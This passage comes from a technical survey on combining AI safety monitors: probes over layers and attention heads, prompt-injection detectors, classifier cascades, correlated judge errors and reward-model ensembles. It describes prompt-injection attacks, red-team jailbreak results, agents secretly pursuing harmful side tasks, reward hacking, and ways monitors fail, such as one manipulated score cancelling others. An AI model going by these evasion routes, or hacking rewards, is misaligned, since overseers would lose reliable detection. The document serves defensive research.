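| Layer | Harmless average | Harmless standard deviation | New input | Standard deviations above average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 1 | 11 | 6 |
| 40 | 20 | 4 | 22 | 0.5 |
| 70 | 100 | 20 | 105 | 0.25 |

The maximum is 105, from layer 70, whose score is within its normal range. If scores are normally distributed, a 1% false alarm rate requires a threshold of about 147. Layer 10's score would have to rise 142 standard deviations above its average to reach that threshold, so the monitor in effect depends only on layer 70.

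The remedy is to standardise each layer's score with the average $\mu_\ell$ and standard deviation $\sigma_\ell$ that it has on harmless inputs:

$$z_\ell = \frac{s_\ell-\mu_\ell}{\sigma_\ell}.$$

The maximum is now 6, from layer 10, well above the threshold of 2.71 for three independent layers. The scores also need to be standardised before taking the mean. If the layers are independent, the raw mean for this input is only 0.6 standard deviations above its normal value, because noise from layer 70 dominates it. The mean of the standardised scores is 3.9 standard deviations above its normal value.

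Standardising gives a useless layer as much influence as a useful one. A layer that hardly varies on harmless data can also produce a very large $z_\ell$ from a trivial change.

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) train a separate lie-detecting probe on each of six layers. They divide each layer's activations by their typical size before fitting, then pass each probe's score through a sigmoid. The scores are comparable because all six probes learn to predict the same labels as probabilities. Dividing the activations makes training easier but would not by itself make the scores comparable, because the learned weights could undo it.

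EleutherAI uses detectors that learn without examples of bad behaviour. One of them uses the *Mahalanobis distance*, which measures how far a layer's activations lie from their average on trusted inputs, relative to how much they usually vary in that direction, so the score is already standardised.

### Attention Tracker

*Attention Tracker* (Hung, Ko and colleagues, 2024) describes an early detector of *prompt injection* built from a handful of selected heads. In prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in text that the model is supposed to treat as data, such as an email it has to summarise. Hung and colleagues noticed that certain heads shift their attention from the user's instruction to the attacker's during these attacks.

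The detector starts with the last token of the prompt, which most directly influences the first word of the answer. Each head $h$ distributes attention weights $\alpha_i^h$ from that token over the text, and the weights add up to 1. The head's score is the share that goes to the tokens of the user's instruction $I$:

$$A_h=\sum_{i\in I}\alpha_i^h.$$

To find the useful heads, Hung and colleagues had GPT-4 write 30 random sentences and paired them with an instruction to say a certain word. They made 30 attack versions by appending a command to ignore that instruction and say something else. For each head they computed the average $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of $A_h$ on the normal sentences ($N$) and the attack sentences ($A$), and kept the head if

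$$\mu_N-k\,\sigma_N>\mu_A+k\,\sigma_A,\qquad k=4.$$

A head might give the instruction an average of 60% of its attention normally and 20% under attack. If both standard deviations are 4 percentage points, the head passes, because four standard deviations below the normal average is 44%, which exceeds the 36% that is four above the attack average. If both are 6 points, it fails, because the lower bound on normal attention falls to 36% and the upper bound under attack rises to 44%.

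The final score is the unweighted mean of $A_h$ over the selected heads, and the detector raises an alarm when this mean falls below a threshold. The AUROC was between 0.97 and 1.00 on two collections of attacks and five models of up to 9 billion parameters.

Hung and colleagues also varied $k$ for Llama 3 8B on one of the collections. The model has 1,024 heads, which turns the published percentages into approximate numbers:

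| Selection | Share of heads | Number of heads | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| All heads | 100% | 1,024 | 0.821 |
| $k=0$ | 83.5% | 855 | 0.824 |
| $k=1$ | 42.8% | 438 | 0.825 |
| $k=2$ | 10.4% | 106 | 0.906 |
| $k=3$ | 2.1% | 22 | 0.985 |
| $k=4$ | 0.3% | 3 | 0.986 |
| $k=5$ | 0.1% | 1 | 0.869 |

Averaging all the heads dilutes the signal, while the single head left at $k=5$ has no others to average out its errors. Performance hardly changes between 3 and 22 heads. The default, $k=4$, is at the edge of this range, and raising $k$ to 5 lowers performance by 0.117. A standard deviation estimated from 30 sentences is accurate only to within about 13%, so chance partly determines which heads pass a strict limit. Someone repeating the procedure on another model might prefer $k=3$, which would leave more heads to spare.

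### Choosing a few heads among a thousand

Testing 1,024 heads on 60 sentences creates a multiple-comparison problem like that of 1,024 tokens, because some useless heads will by luck seem to respond to attacks. For a useless head with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ in both groups, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is $\sigma\sqrt{2/30}$, or about $0.26\sigma$. At $k=0$, half of all useless heads would pass. A Bonferroni correction that keeps the chance of selecting any useless head at 1% requires a difference of about 4.6 standard errors, which corresponds to $k=0.6$.

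The default of $k=4$ requires the two groups of sentences to differ by 31 standard errors, far more than needed to guard against chance. Even the 438 heads selected at $k=1$ are very unlikely to be due to chance, yet averaging them detects attacks no better than averaging all heads. Most of these heads respond to the attack sentences, but too weakly to help classify a single prompt. The rule at $k=4$ keeps only heads that separate the two groups almost perfectly on their own. Adding sentences would not loosen this rule, because it compares the difference between the groups with the spread of individual sentences. An ordinary significance test compares the difference with the standard error of the averages, which shrinks as sentences are added, so the test would admit ever weaker heads.

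Ranking heads by accuracy is more affected by luck. *AISA* (Song, Xie and Yin, 2026) trains one probe per head to recognise harmful prompts, ranks the probes by validation accuracy and averages the probabilities from the top 16. Suppose all 1,024 heads of a model had a true accuracy of 80% and made independent errors. The best head would score about 95% on 60 validation prompts, but only 82% on 3,000, which is roughly the number *AISA* used. Selected heads therefore still need to be tested on new data.

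The number of heads had a similar effect to that in Attention Tracker. As Song and colleagues added heads in order of rank, accuracy rose quickly to a peak and then declined. The decline was small in ordinary chat models and larger in "uncensored" ones, whose developers had trained them to comply with any request. Using 16 heads of Llama-3.1-8B gave a mean accuracy of 0.919 over 13 test sets, about the same as the 0.920 of OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, which read the prompts as text.

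A strict limit doesn't protect against unrepresentative selection data. Every attack sentence in Attention Tracker was a normal sentence with a command added, so the attack versions were always longer. A head's attention weights add up to 1, so extra text leaves less attention for the instruction even if the text is harmless. Hung and colleagues checked this and found that attention to the instruction falls only slowly as the data gets longer.

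The test may also have resembled the selection data too closely. One of the two collections contains no user instructions, so the researchers added the instruction they had used to select heads. When they tried 14 instructions on a small Qwen model, the AUROC ranged from 0.893 to 0.979, and the instruction from the selection data gave the highest value.

### Attacks that succeed and attacks that fail

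Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, repeated the selection on two newer open models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B. The same rule, with $k=4$ and 30 sentences of each kind, selected 19 heads in Qwen and 12 in Gemma. They changed the head score to the attention on the user's task divided by the total attention on the task and the outside text. A head that gives 4% of its attention to the task, 1% to the outside text and the rest to formatting scores 0.8. On the original scale it would score 0.04 and could barely affect the mean, so the change makes the heads' influence on the mean more equal.

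They then tested the mean over the selected heads on 2,000 attacks per model and 1,000 harmless prompts in the same format. Two language-model judgments determined whether the model had followed the hidden instruction, and a third settled doubtful cases. For comparison, the table includes PIShield, a probe trained to distinguish prompts with an injection from clean ones using the last prompt token at a single layer.

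| Attacks compared with harmless prompts | Attention Tracker, Qwen | Attention Tracker, Gemma | PIShield, Qwen | PIShield, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful | 0.949 | 0.887 | 0.637 | 0.821 |
| Failed | 0.691 | 0.636 | 0.898 | 0.980 |
| All | 0.794 | 0.707 | 0.793 | 0.935 |

On Qwen, the two detectors look equally good when all attacks are scored together, but they detect nearly opposite things. Attention Tracker responds when the outside text has captured the model's attention, which must happen for the model to obey that text. PIShield responds to the presence of an injection, and Gupta and Tembey suggest that an injection obvious enough for the model to recognise is also easier to refuse. An operator would therefore choose Attention Tracker to stop hijacked answers and PIShield to find the attackers.

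The AUROC for all attacks is the average of the AUROCs for successful and failed attacks, weighted by the number of attacks in each group. For Attention Tracker on Qwen, 800 attacks succeeded and 1,200 failed, which gives $0.4\times0.949+0.6\times0.691=0.794$. This mix is partly the researchers' choice, because they replaced 53 failed attacks on Qwen and 234 on Gemma with strengthened versions that succeeded, to make the test harder. With the original mix and the same AUROC within each group, the overall figure for Gemma would have been 0.68 instead of 0.71, although the detector would be no worse.

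The strengthened attacks also end with a line telling the model to treat the hidden instruction as the controlling request, and that line might itself attract attention. These attacks make up 41% of the successful attacks on Gemma, so the wording could explain some of the gap there. They make up only 7% on Qwen, where the gap is just as large.

The attacks, prompt format and head score all differ from those used in 2024, when Attention Tracker's AUROC was close to 1, so these results don't show that it has become less effective. In the earlier experiments, the types of attack that succeeded more often also drew more attention away from the instruction, which hinted at the same pattern.

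### Averaging layer scores or joining the layers

A monitor that uses several layers can score each one separately and average the scores, or it can concatenate the activations into one long list and train a single probe on it. The all-layer probe of *Constitutional Classifiers++* takes the second approach. For a linear probe, concatenation is still a sum of layer scores:

$$w\cdot[x_1,\dots,x_L]=\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}w_\ell\cdot x_\ell.$$

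The difference arises because each separately trained probe is trained to do the whole task alone, while a jointly trained probe can use one layer to correct another. Suppose a harmful text raises layer A's score by 1 and leaves layer B's unchanged. Both scores contain the same noise from the text's topic, with a standard deviation of 1, and each has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. Layer A alone separates harmful from harmless texts by about one standard deviation, and the average of the two layers separates them by only about half. Subtracting B from A cancels the shared noise and separates them by about 3.5 standard deviations.

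This gain depends on the noise in the two layers being correlated in the same way on new data. A joint probe also has more weights to fit. For Llama-3.3-70B, it would need 655,360 weights, compared with 8,192 for one layer.

Hollinsworth and colleagues tried both approaches with probes for knowingly false statements, trained on FIBS, a collection of about 163,000 labelled conversations. After each step that an AI agent takes, they add a question such as whether it did anything the user had not asked for. They fill in first the lying and then the truthful answer, and let each layer's probe score both. The averaged probes use

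$$\bar s=\frac{1}{|\mathcal L|}\sum_{\ell\in\mathcal L}\left[\sigma(s_\ell^{\text{lie}})-\sigma(s_\ell^{\text{truth}})\right],$$

where $\sigma$ is now the sigmoid and $\mathcal L$ contains the layers whose probes reached a training loss below 0.6. Guessing gives a loss of 0.69, so this is a very lenient test, and all six layers passed it. The sigmoids also limit how much one layer can contribute. If one layer is certain of a lie and the other five see no difference between the answers, the average is only 0.17, while the maximum would be 1.

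One kind of joint probe concatenates the activations from all layers at each token and summarises how they vary over the text. The other is a small transformer that attends over both tokens and layers. On SHADE-Arena, a test in which agents secretly pursue a harmful side task, all the probes scored within 0.05 AUROC of one another on most of the larger models. The exception was Kimi K3, a large Chinese open-weight model, where both joint probes reached 0.98, while averaging reached 0.89 with linear probes and 0.94 with small neural networks.

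The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of how layers are combined, because the averaged probes read only one token, near the end of the added answer, while the joint probes read the whole final exchange. The extra tokens could account for the entire gap on Kimi K3. Size alone can't explain it, because the averaged neural networks have 11.0 million parameters, twice as many as the concatenating probe.

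EleutherAI's experiments come closer to a direct comparison. They used "quirky" language models, trained to answer correctly when the prompt contains one set of names and to follow a faulty rule when it contains another. The detectors learned only from normal, easy questions and had to flag the faulty behaviour on hard ones. For one detector, the researchers estimated how much replacing each attention head's output with its average would change the answer. Computing a Mahalanobis distance from these effects in each layer and then combining the layer scores gave an AUROC of 0.805, while concatenating all the effects before computing the distance gave 0.755. In three other matched comparisons, scoring layers separately gave a higher AUROC twice, by about 0.01, and a lower one once, by 0.004.

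The difference is probably larger because the Mahalanobis distance requires an estimate of how every pair of features varies together. The model, Mistral 7B, has 32 layers of 32 heads. This requires estimating 528 variances and covariances for one layer, but 524,800 for all 1,024 heads together. Limited trusted data isn't enough to estimate so many values well. Concatenation is therefore riskier for a detector that must learn what is normal than for a classifier with 163,000 labelled examples.

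A detector that combines layers can perform much better than one that uses a typical single layer. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) reports single-layer averages and combined results for many detectors. With Mistral on questions about whether one sentence implies another, one detector averaged an AUROC of 0.630 across single layers and reached 0.814 when it combined them. If scores were normally distributed, averaging about seven equally good, independent layers would give the same improvement.

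The gain depends on the layers being right more often than wrong. On addition problems, another detector had an average AUROC of 0.447, which is below chance, and combining the layers lowered it to 0.408. A single layer can also beat the combination. On modular arithmetic with Llama 3.1 8B, the Mahalanobis detector reached an AUROC of 1.000 at layer 10 and 0.964 with all layers combined. However, finding the best layer requires labelled examples of the faulty behaviour, which this kind of detector is meant to work without.

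None of these experiments compares the maximum over layers with the mean. Taking the maximum would probably raise the threshold less over layers or heads than over long texts. With independent normal scores and a 1% false alarm rate, the threshold is 2.93 standard deviations for six layers and 4.62 for 5,120 heads, and it doesn't rise with the length of the input. But if neighbouring layers all respond to the same failure, the maximum's ability to find a lone signal helps little, and an error in any one layer can still cause a false alarm.

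### Learned weights over heads

Between a plain mean over all heads and a strict selection lies a weighted sum. *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* compares the plain mean with learned weights on models with 448 to 4,096 heads. If a head gives token $j$ an attention weight $p_j$, its score is

$$1-\sum_j p_j^2,$$

which is 0 when all the attention goes to one token and approaches 1 when it is spread thinly. All heads therefore share the same scale. The paper's theory also predicts the direction in advance, with widely spread attention pointing to a wrong answer.

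The plain mean reached an average AUROC of 0.736 over five models and five sets of questions. Learning a weight for each head added 0.141 when the test questions came from the same set as the training questions. On a different set, the learned weights and the plain mean differed by 0.001. The weights mostly reflected which heads mattered for one kind of question.

The plain mean nearly failed on one model, which is not visible in the average across models. On Llama-3.1-8B it reached only 0.536, barely above chance, while learned weights reached 0.879 on new trivia questions from the same dataset as the training questions. That model's heads carry the information, but an equal-weight average over all of them fails to extract it. An operator would have needed labelled examples from the intended use to know this in advance.

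### Sparse features

Researchers can also split a layer into far more components than it has heads. A *sparse autoencoder* rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of thousands of features, only a few of which are active on any token. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues, 2026) used such features to study why models judge the urgency of a medical case differently when they must pick a letter from A to D than when they answer freely. Both prompts in each pair contained the same case description, but one followed it with 50 to 60 tokens of multiple-choice instructions.

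To compare the two, the researchers summarised each feature by its maximum over the tokens. In the autoencoder for their Qwen model, only 100 of 65,536 features can be active on a token, so an average feature is active on about 0.15% of tokens, and its mean would be calculated almost entirely from zeros. Suppose a feature for chest pain has a value of 8 on one token of a 250-token case. Adding 55 tokens of instructions lowers its mean from 0.032 to 0.026, a difference of about 20% by the measure used in the study, while its maximum remains 8. Judging by the mean, the model would seem to treat the case differently, although only the length has changed.

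The maximum can also hide a real change. If a feature has a value of 5 on twenty tokens of one text and on two tokens of another equally long text, and is zero elsewhere, its maximum is the same in both texts but its mean is ten times higher in the first. Fraile Navarro and colleagues therefore used the maximum, the mean over all tokens, and the mean over only the tokens that both prompts share when they looked for the overall direction in which the two formats differ.

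The design limits what can be learned from an unchanged maximum, because these models process text from left to right, so instructions at the end can't alter the features of the case description before them. The maximum of a medical feature can change only if a word in the instructions activates it more strongly than anything in the case does, which is unlikely. The same medical features are therefore almost certain to appear in both formats. The study's measurements at the last token before the answer are more informative, because that token follows the instructions. At that token, the medical features were inactive in the multiple-choice format, and the urgency of the case was harder to read from the activations.

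## Combining several monitors

Attention heads and layers all belong to the model under observation, so a disguise that works on one may work on many. An operator can also combine complete monitors that work in different ways, such as a probe and a separate language model. As with layers, there are usually few monitors, so taking their maximum raises the threshold only slightly. The gain from combining them depends mainly on whether they fail on the same cases.

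### Three monitors, four rules

Suppose three monitors each have a false alarm rate of 1% and a recall of 80%, and their errors are independent. If each monitor raises an alarm with probability $p$, at least $k$ of the three do so with probability

$$\sum_{j=k}^{3}\binom{3}{j}\,p^{\,j}(1-p)^{3-j}.$$

Setting $p$ to 0.01 gives the false alarm rate of the vote, and setting it to 0.8 gives the recall.

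| Rule | False alarm rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| One monitor alone | 1% | 80% |
| Any alarm | 2.97% | 99.2% |
| Two of three | 0.03% | 89.6% |
| All three | 0.0001% | 51.2% |

Requiring alarms from two of three monitors catches more harmful cases and raises fewer false alarms than using a single monitor. The table doesn't show which voting rule is best, because the any-alarm rule also flags about 100 times as many harmless cases as the two-of-three rule. A fair comparison requires adjusting the monitors' thresholds until every rule has the same overall false alarm rate.

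That requires an assumption about the scores, so we assume they are normal with a standard deviation of 1 and that harm raises a monitor's score by 3.17, which gives the 80% recall above. In the next table, the overall false alarm rate is fixed at 1%. The table also covers attacks that only one of the three monitors can recognise, while the other two score them like harmless text.

| Rule | False alarm rate allowed per monitor | Recall, all three recognise the harm | Recall, only one does |
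|---|---|---|---|
| Any alarm | 0.33% | 96.6% | 68% |
| Two of three | 5.9% | 99.1% | 11% |
| All three | 21.5% | 97.4% | 5% |
| Mean score | (no separate votes) | 99.9% | 31% |

When all three monitors recognise the harm, the any-alarm rule drops from first place to last. Unanimity rises from 51.2% to 97.4% because each monitor is allowed to flag a fifth of harmless cases. The mean does best because it uses the size of each score, which a vote discards. When only one monitor recognises the harm, the any-alarm rule does far better than the other rules. Averaging therefore suits monitors that look for the same harm by different methods, while the any-alarm rule suits monitors that each look for a different harm, such as weapons or malware.

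### Shared errors

Suppose instead that the three monitors always agree on a random half of all cases and are independent on the other half. Each still has a false alarm rate of 1% and a recall of 80%, but the correlation between any two monitors' errors is 0.5. The unanimity rule then has a false alarm rate of 0.5%, which is 5,000 times the rate for fully independent monitors. The any-alarm rule misses 10.4% of attacks instead of 0.8%, but its false alarm rate falls from 2.97% to 1.99% because false alarms tend to coincide.

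A common summary of the loss is the *effective number* of monitors,

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho},$$

where $\rho$ is the average correlation between two monitors' errors. It is the number of independent monitors whose average would vary as much as the average of the $n$ correlated ones, and it can never exceed $1/\rho$.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the error correlation among nine language models from seven model families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the majority view of 100 people counted as correct. The average error correlation was 0.39, which makes the nine judges worth 2.2 independent ones and limits any larger panel of the same kind to 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. The best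 single judge was right 71.8% of the time and the majority vote 72.0%, compared with about 94% for the majority vote in a simulation of independent judges with the same error rates. More sophisticated weighting of the votes closed at most 11% of that gap, even with access to the correct answers.

A third of Kohli's items came from those that people disagreed on most, so some of the shared errors may be on questions without a clear answer. But the effective number was also about 2 on RewardBench, which tests whether a model can pick the better of two chatbot answers.

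More accurate judges are not necessarily more independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs from RewardBench. The judges' average accuracy was 92%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. Using judges from different companies barely helped. Two leading models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 for two of Google's Gemini models. The correlation between a leading model and a small open one was only 0.07.

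Adding five small open models to six leading ones doubled the effective number of judges on RewardBench from 1.9 to 3.8. But the panel of eleven was right 91.5% of the time, while three leading models from different companies were right 93.3% of the time, because the extra votes came from weaker judges. On 300 pairs from a safety dataset, the panel of eleven did better than the three models, at 71.3% to 68.0%, though that is too few pairs to be sure of a difference this size.

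The average correlation also leaves out how errors combine across more than two monitors. Suppose three monitors each miss 20% of attacks and every pair misses 4% together, as they would if their errors were independent, so all pairwise correlations are zero. The share of attacks that all three miss can be anything from 0 to 4%. A rule that flags an attack when any monitor raises an alarm therefore has a recall between 96% and 100%, and no measurement on pairs can narrow that range.

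Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves the general result and measures the gap on mathematics problems. All 67 language models in the study failed on 5.2% of the problems, while a statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. The 5.2% represents 17 problems, and an error in the answer key would also look like a shared failure. Chen points out that no vote, cascade or other rule that returns one of the models' answers can be right when every model is wrong. Averaging monitors' scores avoids this limit, because the mean of three scores can exceed its threshold even when each score falls just short of its own.

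Hossain and colleagues found that errors concentrated in a small group of judges can lower the average correlation while making majority verdicts less reliable. No fixed voting rule in their tests was best for every pattern of errors, so they recommend using a small set of cases with trusted labels to choose the rule. On eight outside datasets, this procedure chose the plain majority every time.

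### Averaging scores

An average needs scores on a common scale, as it does for layers, but separate monitors can differ in more than their mean and spread. One may output a probability and another a rating from 1 to 10, where the step from 8 to 9 may represent a larger difference than the step from 2 to 3. In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) note that converting scores to ranks doesn't make them safe to add, and suggest fitting each monitor's scale to a common target on separate data.

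The scale also affects whether one extreme score can outweigh two moderate ones. Suppose one monitor gives a 99.9% probability of harm and two others give 20%. The mean probability is 47%, which falls short of a 50% threshold. If the operator averages *log-odds* instead, meaning $\ln(p/(1-p))$, the result corresponds to 80% and the case is flagged. An extremely low score has just as much influence. With probabilities of 0.1%, 80% and 80%, the mean probability is 53%, but the mean log-odds correspond to 20%. An attacker who can push one monitor's score low enough can therefore prevent a flag even when the other two scores are high. The any-alarm rule avoids this problem because a low score from one monitor can't cancel another's alarm.

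Theory explains when each rule is right. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, the best rule at a given false alarm rate flags the cases with the highest *likelihood ratio*, the probability of the observed scores in a harmful case divided by their probability in a harmless one. For monitors that are independent within each class, this is the product of their separate ratios:

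$$\Lambda=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\Lambda_i,\qquad \ln\Lambda=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln\Lambda_i.$$

A calibrated monitor's log-odds equal the log of its likelihood ratio $\Lambda_i$ plus a constant, so averaging the log-odds across monitors is optimal. But if each attack affects only one monitor, and is equally likely to affect any of them, the overall likelihood ratio is the average of the $\Lambda_i$. The largest $\Lambda_i$ dominates that average, so the best rule is close to the any-alarm rule.

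In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues combined pairs of monitors by averaging their log-odds as $\alpha z_1+(1-\alpha)z_2$, and compared all systems at a refusal rate of 0.1% on ordinary conversations. The best pair was the all-layer probe and a classifier fine-tuned from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5. It let through substantially fewer attacks than either monitor alone, and fewer than a pair of language-model classifiers, which takes more compute to run. McKenzie and colleagues had found that averaging was the most consistent way to merge a probe's score with a language model's.

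The researchers tuned $\alpha$ for each pair on the same test attacks they used to report the result, so every pair looks somewhat better than it would on new attacks. The bias is probably small for the winning pair, because equal weights did almost as well as the tuned ones. It also can't easily explain the ranking, since the pair of language-model classifiers had its weight tuned the same way.

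Cunningham and colleagues explain the gain by showing that the probe and the classifier rank the attack attempts less similarly than the two classifiers do. Rank correlation is only indirect evidence about shared errors, because two good monitors should agree about which attempts are harmful, and a noisy monitor would have a low correlation with everything. But the probe alone nearly matched the Haiku classifier, so noise is an unlikely explanation. The comparison doesn't include an any-alarm rule, so it shows the value of a second, different monitor more clearly than the value of averaging.

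### Why a cascade is partly an AND rule

A simple cascade uses the unanimity rule: it refuses a request only if both its low-compute first monitor and its higher-compute second monitor flag it. If the first monitor catches 95% of attacks and the second catches 90%, the cascade catches between 85% and 90%, or 85.5% if their errors are independent. Improving the second monitor can't recover attacks that the first one misses.

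The first threshold therefore has to be loose, but a looser threshold escalates more traffic and so uses more compute. If the first stage uses compute $c_1$, the second uses $c_2$, and a share $e$ of traffic is escalated, the average compute is $c_1+e\,c_2$. In an early cascade by Cunningham and colleagues, the first stage used a third as much compute as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic, so it accounted for about 77% of the total. Replacing it with a probe, which reuses activations that the chatbot computes anyway, removed nearly all of the first stage's compute. Cunningham and colleagues kept to this simple two-stage design. Hua and colleagues (2025) study more generally how best to combine monitors within a limited budget.

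The final system protects Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic during a month-long trial that ended on January 1, 2026. For those exchanges the system computes

$$z_{\text{final}}=0.55\,z_{\text{probe}}+0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}.$$

It flagged 0.05% of traffic, or about one in 110 escalated exchanges.

The system is only partly an AND rule, because the second stage averages the two scores instead of requiring the classifier to flag the exchange too. A high probe score can therefore outweigh a low classifier score, but a high classifier score has no effect if the probe score is below the first threshold. Suppose, for illustration, that both thresholds are 0. A probe score of 4 and a classifier score of −3 average to 0.85, so the system refuses, although the classifier alone would not. If the probe score is −1, the exchange never reaches the classifier, even if a classifier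 score of 10 would have raised the average to 3.95.

Human testers tried to break each version, with these results. A *high-risk vulnerability* is an attack that gets detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Refusals in ordinary traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
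| Cascade of two classifiers | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier averaged | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The last system has the lowest rate of vulnerabilities per attempt and by far the lowest cost, about an eighth of the earlier cascade's. There is only weak evidence that it is more robust. At the earlier cascade's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, and would produce one or none about half the time by chance. The last system also refused more ordinary traffic than the earlier cascade, so the two were not compared at the same operating point.

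### An ensemble that grades a benchmark

Combined monitors also grade models before release. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons that classifies chatbot answers as violating or non-violating. Its evaluator combines several language models, some fine-tuned for the task and others only prompted. The benchmark's developers considered several ways to merge the verdicts and chose the one that prioritized repeatable results and a low rate of violations passed as safe. They keep the models and the merging rule secret because a chatbot developer who had them could filter answers through the same ensemble and get a perfect score.

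The price is a high rate of safe answers marked as violations. Ghosh and colleagues argue that this hardly affects the grades, which depend on the ratio between a system's violation rate and that of a reference system with the same bias. That would be true if the error multiplied both rates by the same factor, but false alarms mostly add to them. If $v$ is the true violation rate, $m$ the miss rate and $a$ the false alarm rate of the evaluator, the measured rate is

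$$v(1-m)+(1-v)\,a.$$

Suppose the miss rate $m$ and the false-alarm rate $a$ are both 5%. A system with a true rate of 1% then has a measured rate of 5.9%, and a reference with a true rate of 2% has a measured rate of 6.8%. The true ratio of 0.5 would earn the grade "Very Good", but the measured ratio of 0.87 earns only "Good". False alarms push all ratios towards 1, which makes good systems look worse than they are and bad systems look better.

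The difference between two measured rates is less distorted, because the added part largely cancels and the true difference is multiplied by $1-m-a$. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), attacks raised the average measured rate of unsafe answers across eight open models from 11.08% to 18.65%, a gap of 7.57 points. With the error rates above, the true gap would be 8.4 points, assuming the evaluator errs equally often on attacked and ordinary prompts. Three of the models seemed to become safer under attack, and Maple and colleagues list the evaluator's behaviour among the possible reasons. They also found that language-model judges still tend to mark safe answers as unsafe.

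### When a system is optimised against the aggregate

Developers often train a chatbot to get high scores from a *reward model*, which is itself trained on people's choices between answers. This training favours answers that the reward model overrates, and past some point the reward keeps rising while real quality falls. This is called *overoptimisation* or *reward hacking*. An ensemble of reward models could help if only some of them overrate a bad answer. Because high scores are good here, taking the minimum works like the any-alarm rule, and one low score is enough to give an answer a low combined score.

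*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways to aggregate the scores of five reward models that differed only in their random seeds: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a penalty for disagreement. A larger reward model stood in for human judgment, and the researchers flipped 25% of the training labels to imitate human inconsistency. They drew up to 12,500 answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest aggregate score. With the flipped labels, the mean led to overoptimisation, while the minimum and the penalised mean did not. In reinforcement learning, these two rules reduced overoptimisation but eliminated it only when combined with a small penalty for drifting away from the original model.

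Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used real human preferences in *Helping or Herding?* and found less support for the minimum. The mean was usually the best method or close to it, and the minimum generally did worse, though the differences were small. Variety among the reward models mattered about as much as using an ensemble at all. On one summarisation task, answers produced using a single reward model beat the untuned model's answers 85.3% of the time. The rate rose to 87.3% with five reward models that shared their initial training, and to 90% with five trained separately from the start.

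The two studies searched with very different intensity, since Eisenstein and colleagues chose among at most 64 answers. Afrin and Shihab show how this matters. If $J$ reward models have errors of standard deviation $\sigma$ and average correlation $\rho$, with tails no heavier than normal, the best of $K$ answers by mean score is overrated on average by at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\ln K}\,\sqrt{\frac{1}{J}+\frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho},$$

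apart from any error that is the same for all answers to the prompt. For one reward model the bound is $2.9\sigma$ at 64 answers and $4.3\sigma$ at 12,500. Five independent models lower the second figure to $1.9\sigma$, but with a correlation of 0.5 it is still $3.4\sigma$. A harder search leaves more for a conservative rule to prevent, which may be part of why the minimum looked better in the first study. Label noise is another possible reason.

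The minimum is also sensitive to arbitrary shifts in a model's scores. A reward model trained on choices between pairs of answers learns only the differences between scores, so it can add any constant to its scores for all answers to a prompt. Suppose one model scores answers A and B at 3 and 2, and another scores them at 0 and 2. B has both the higher mean and the higher minimum. If the second model adds 10 to both of its scores, B still has the higher mean, but A now has the higher minimum. To limit such shifts, Eisenstein and colleagues added a term to the training objective that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero.

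Neither rule helps when all members make the same mistake. In the same study, training against an ensemble raised the share of chatbot answers formatted as lists to about 50%, from about 8% in the human preference data, and doubled the length of summaries. Every member rewarded lists and longer summaries, so there was no low score for the minimum to select and no disagreement to penalise. Afrin and Shihab prove that the scores alone can't reveal such an error, because they would be identical if true quality were lower by some amount and every member's error were higher by the same amount. Distinguishing the two cases requires an outside measure of quality.

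Later work supports the same conclusion. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as an ensemble grows, its members' independent errors cancel out but their shared bias remains. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model trained on the average verdict of four evaluators first improved at school mathematics and then got worse, while the average verdict kept rising. Afrin and Shihab compared six rules for choosing among 32 answers to mathematics problems and could not detect a difference in the quality of the chosen answer between any of them and the plain mean. Their test was weak because it used 120 prompts, and only 41% of those had a correct answer among the 32.

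Averaging can also fail when a single evaluator scores a checklist. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that a weighted mean lets easy items make up for a missed critical one. If the critical item has a weight of 3 and seven easy items have a weight of 1 each, an answer that misses only the critical item scores 0.7, while an answer that meets it and only three easy items scores 0.6. The paper's alternative is to group criteria that must all hold and score each group as one item.

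Other researchers require agreement between judges. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) checks the training reward against a stricter one based on the unanimous verdict of three leading models on each criterion. *CUARewardBench* (2025), a test of reward models for computer-use agents, uses an ensemble that returns a verdict of success or failure only if all members agree and otherwise abstains, because a wrong reward does more damage than a discarded example.

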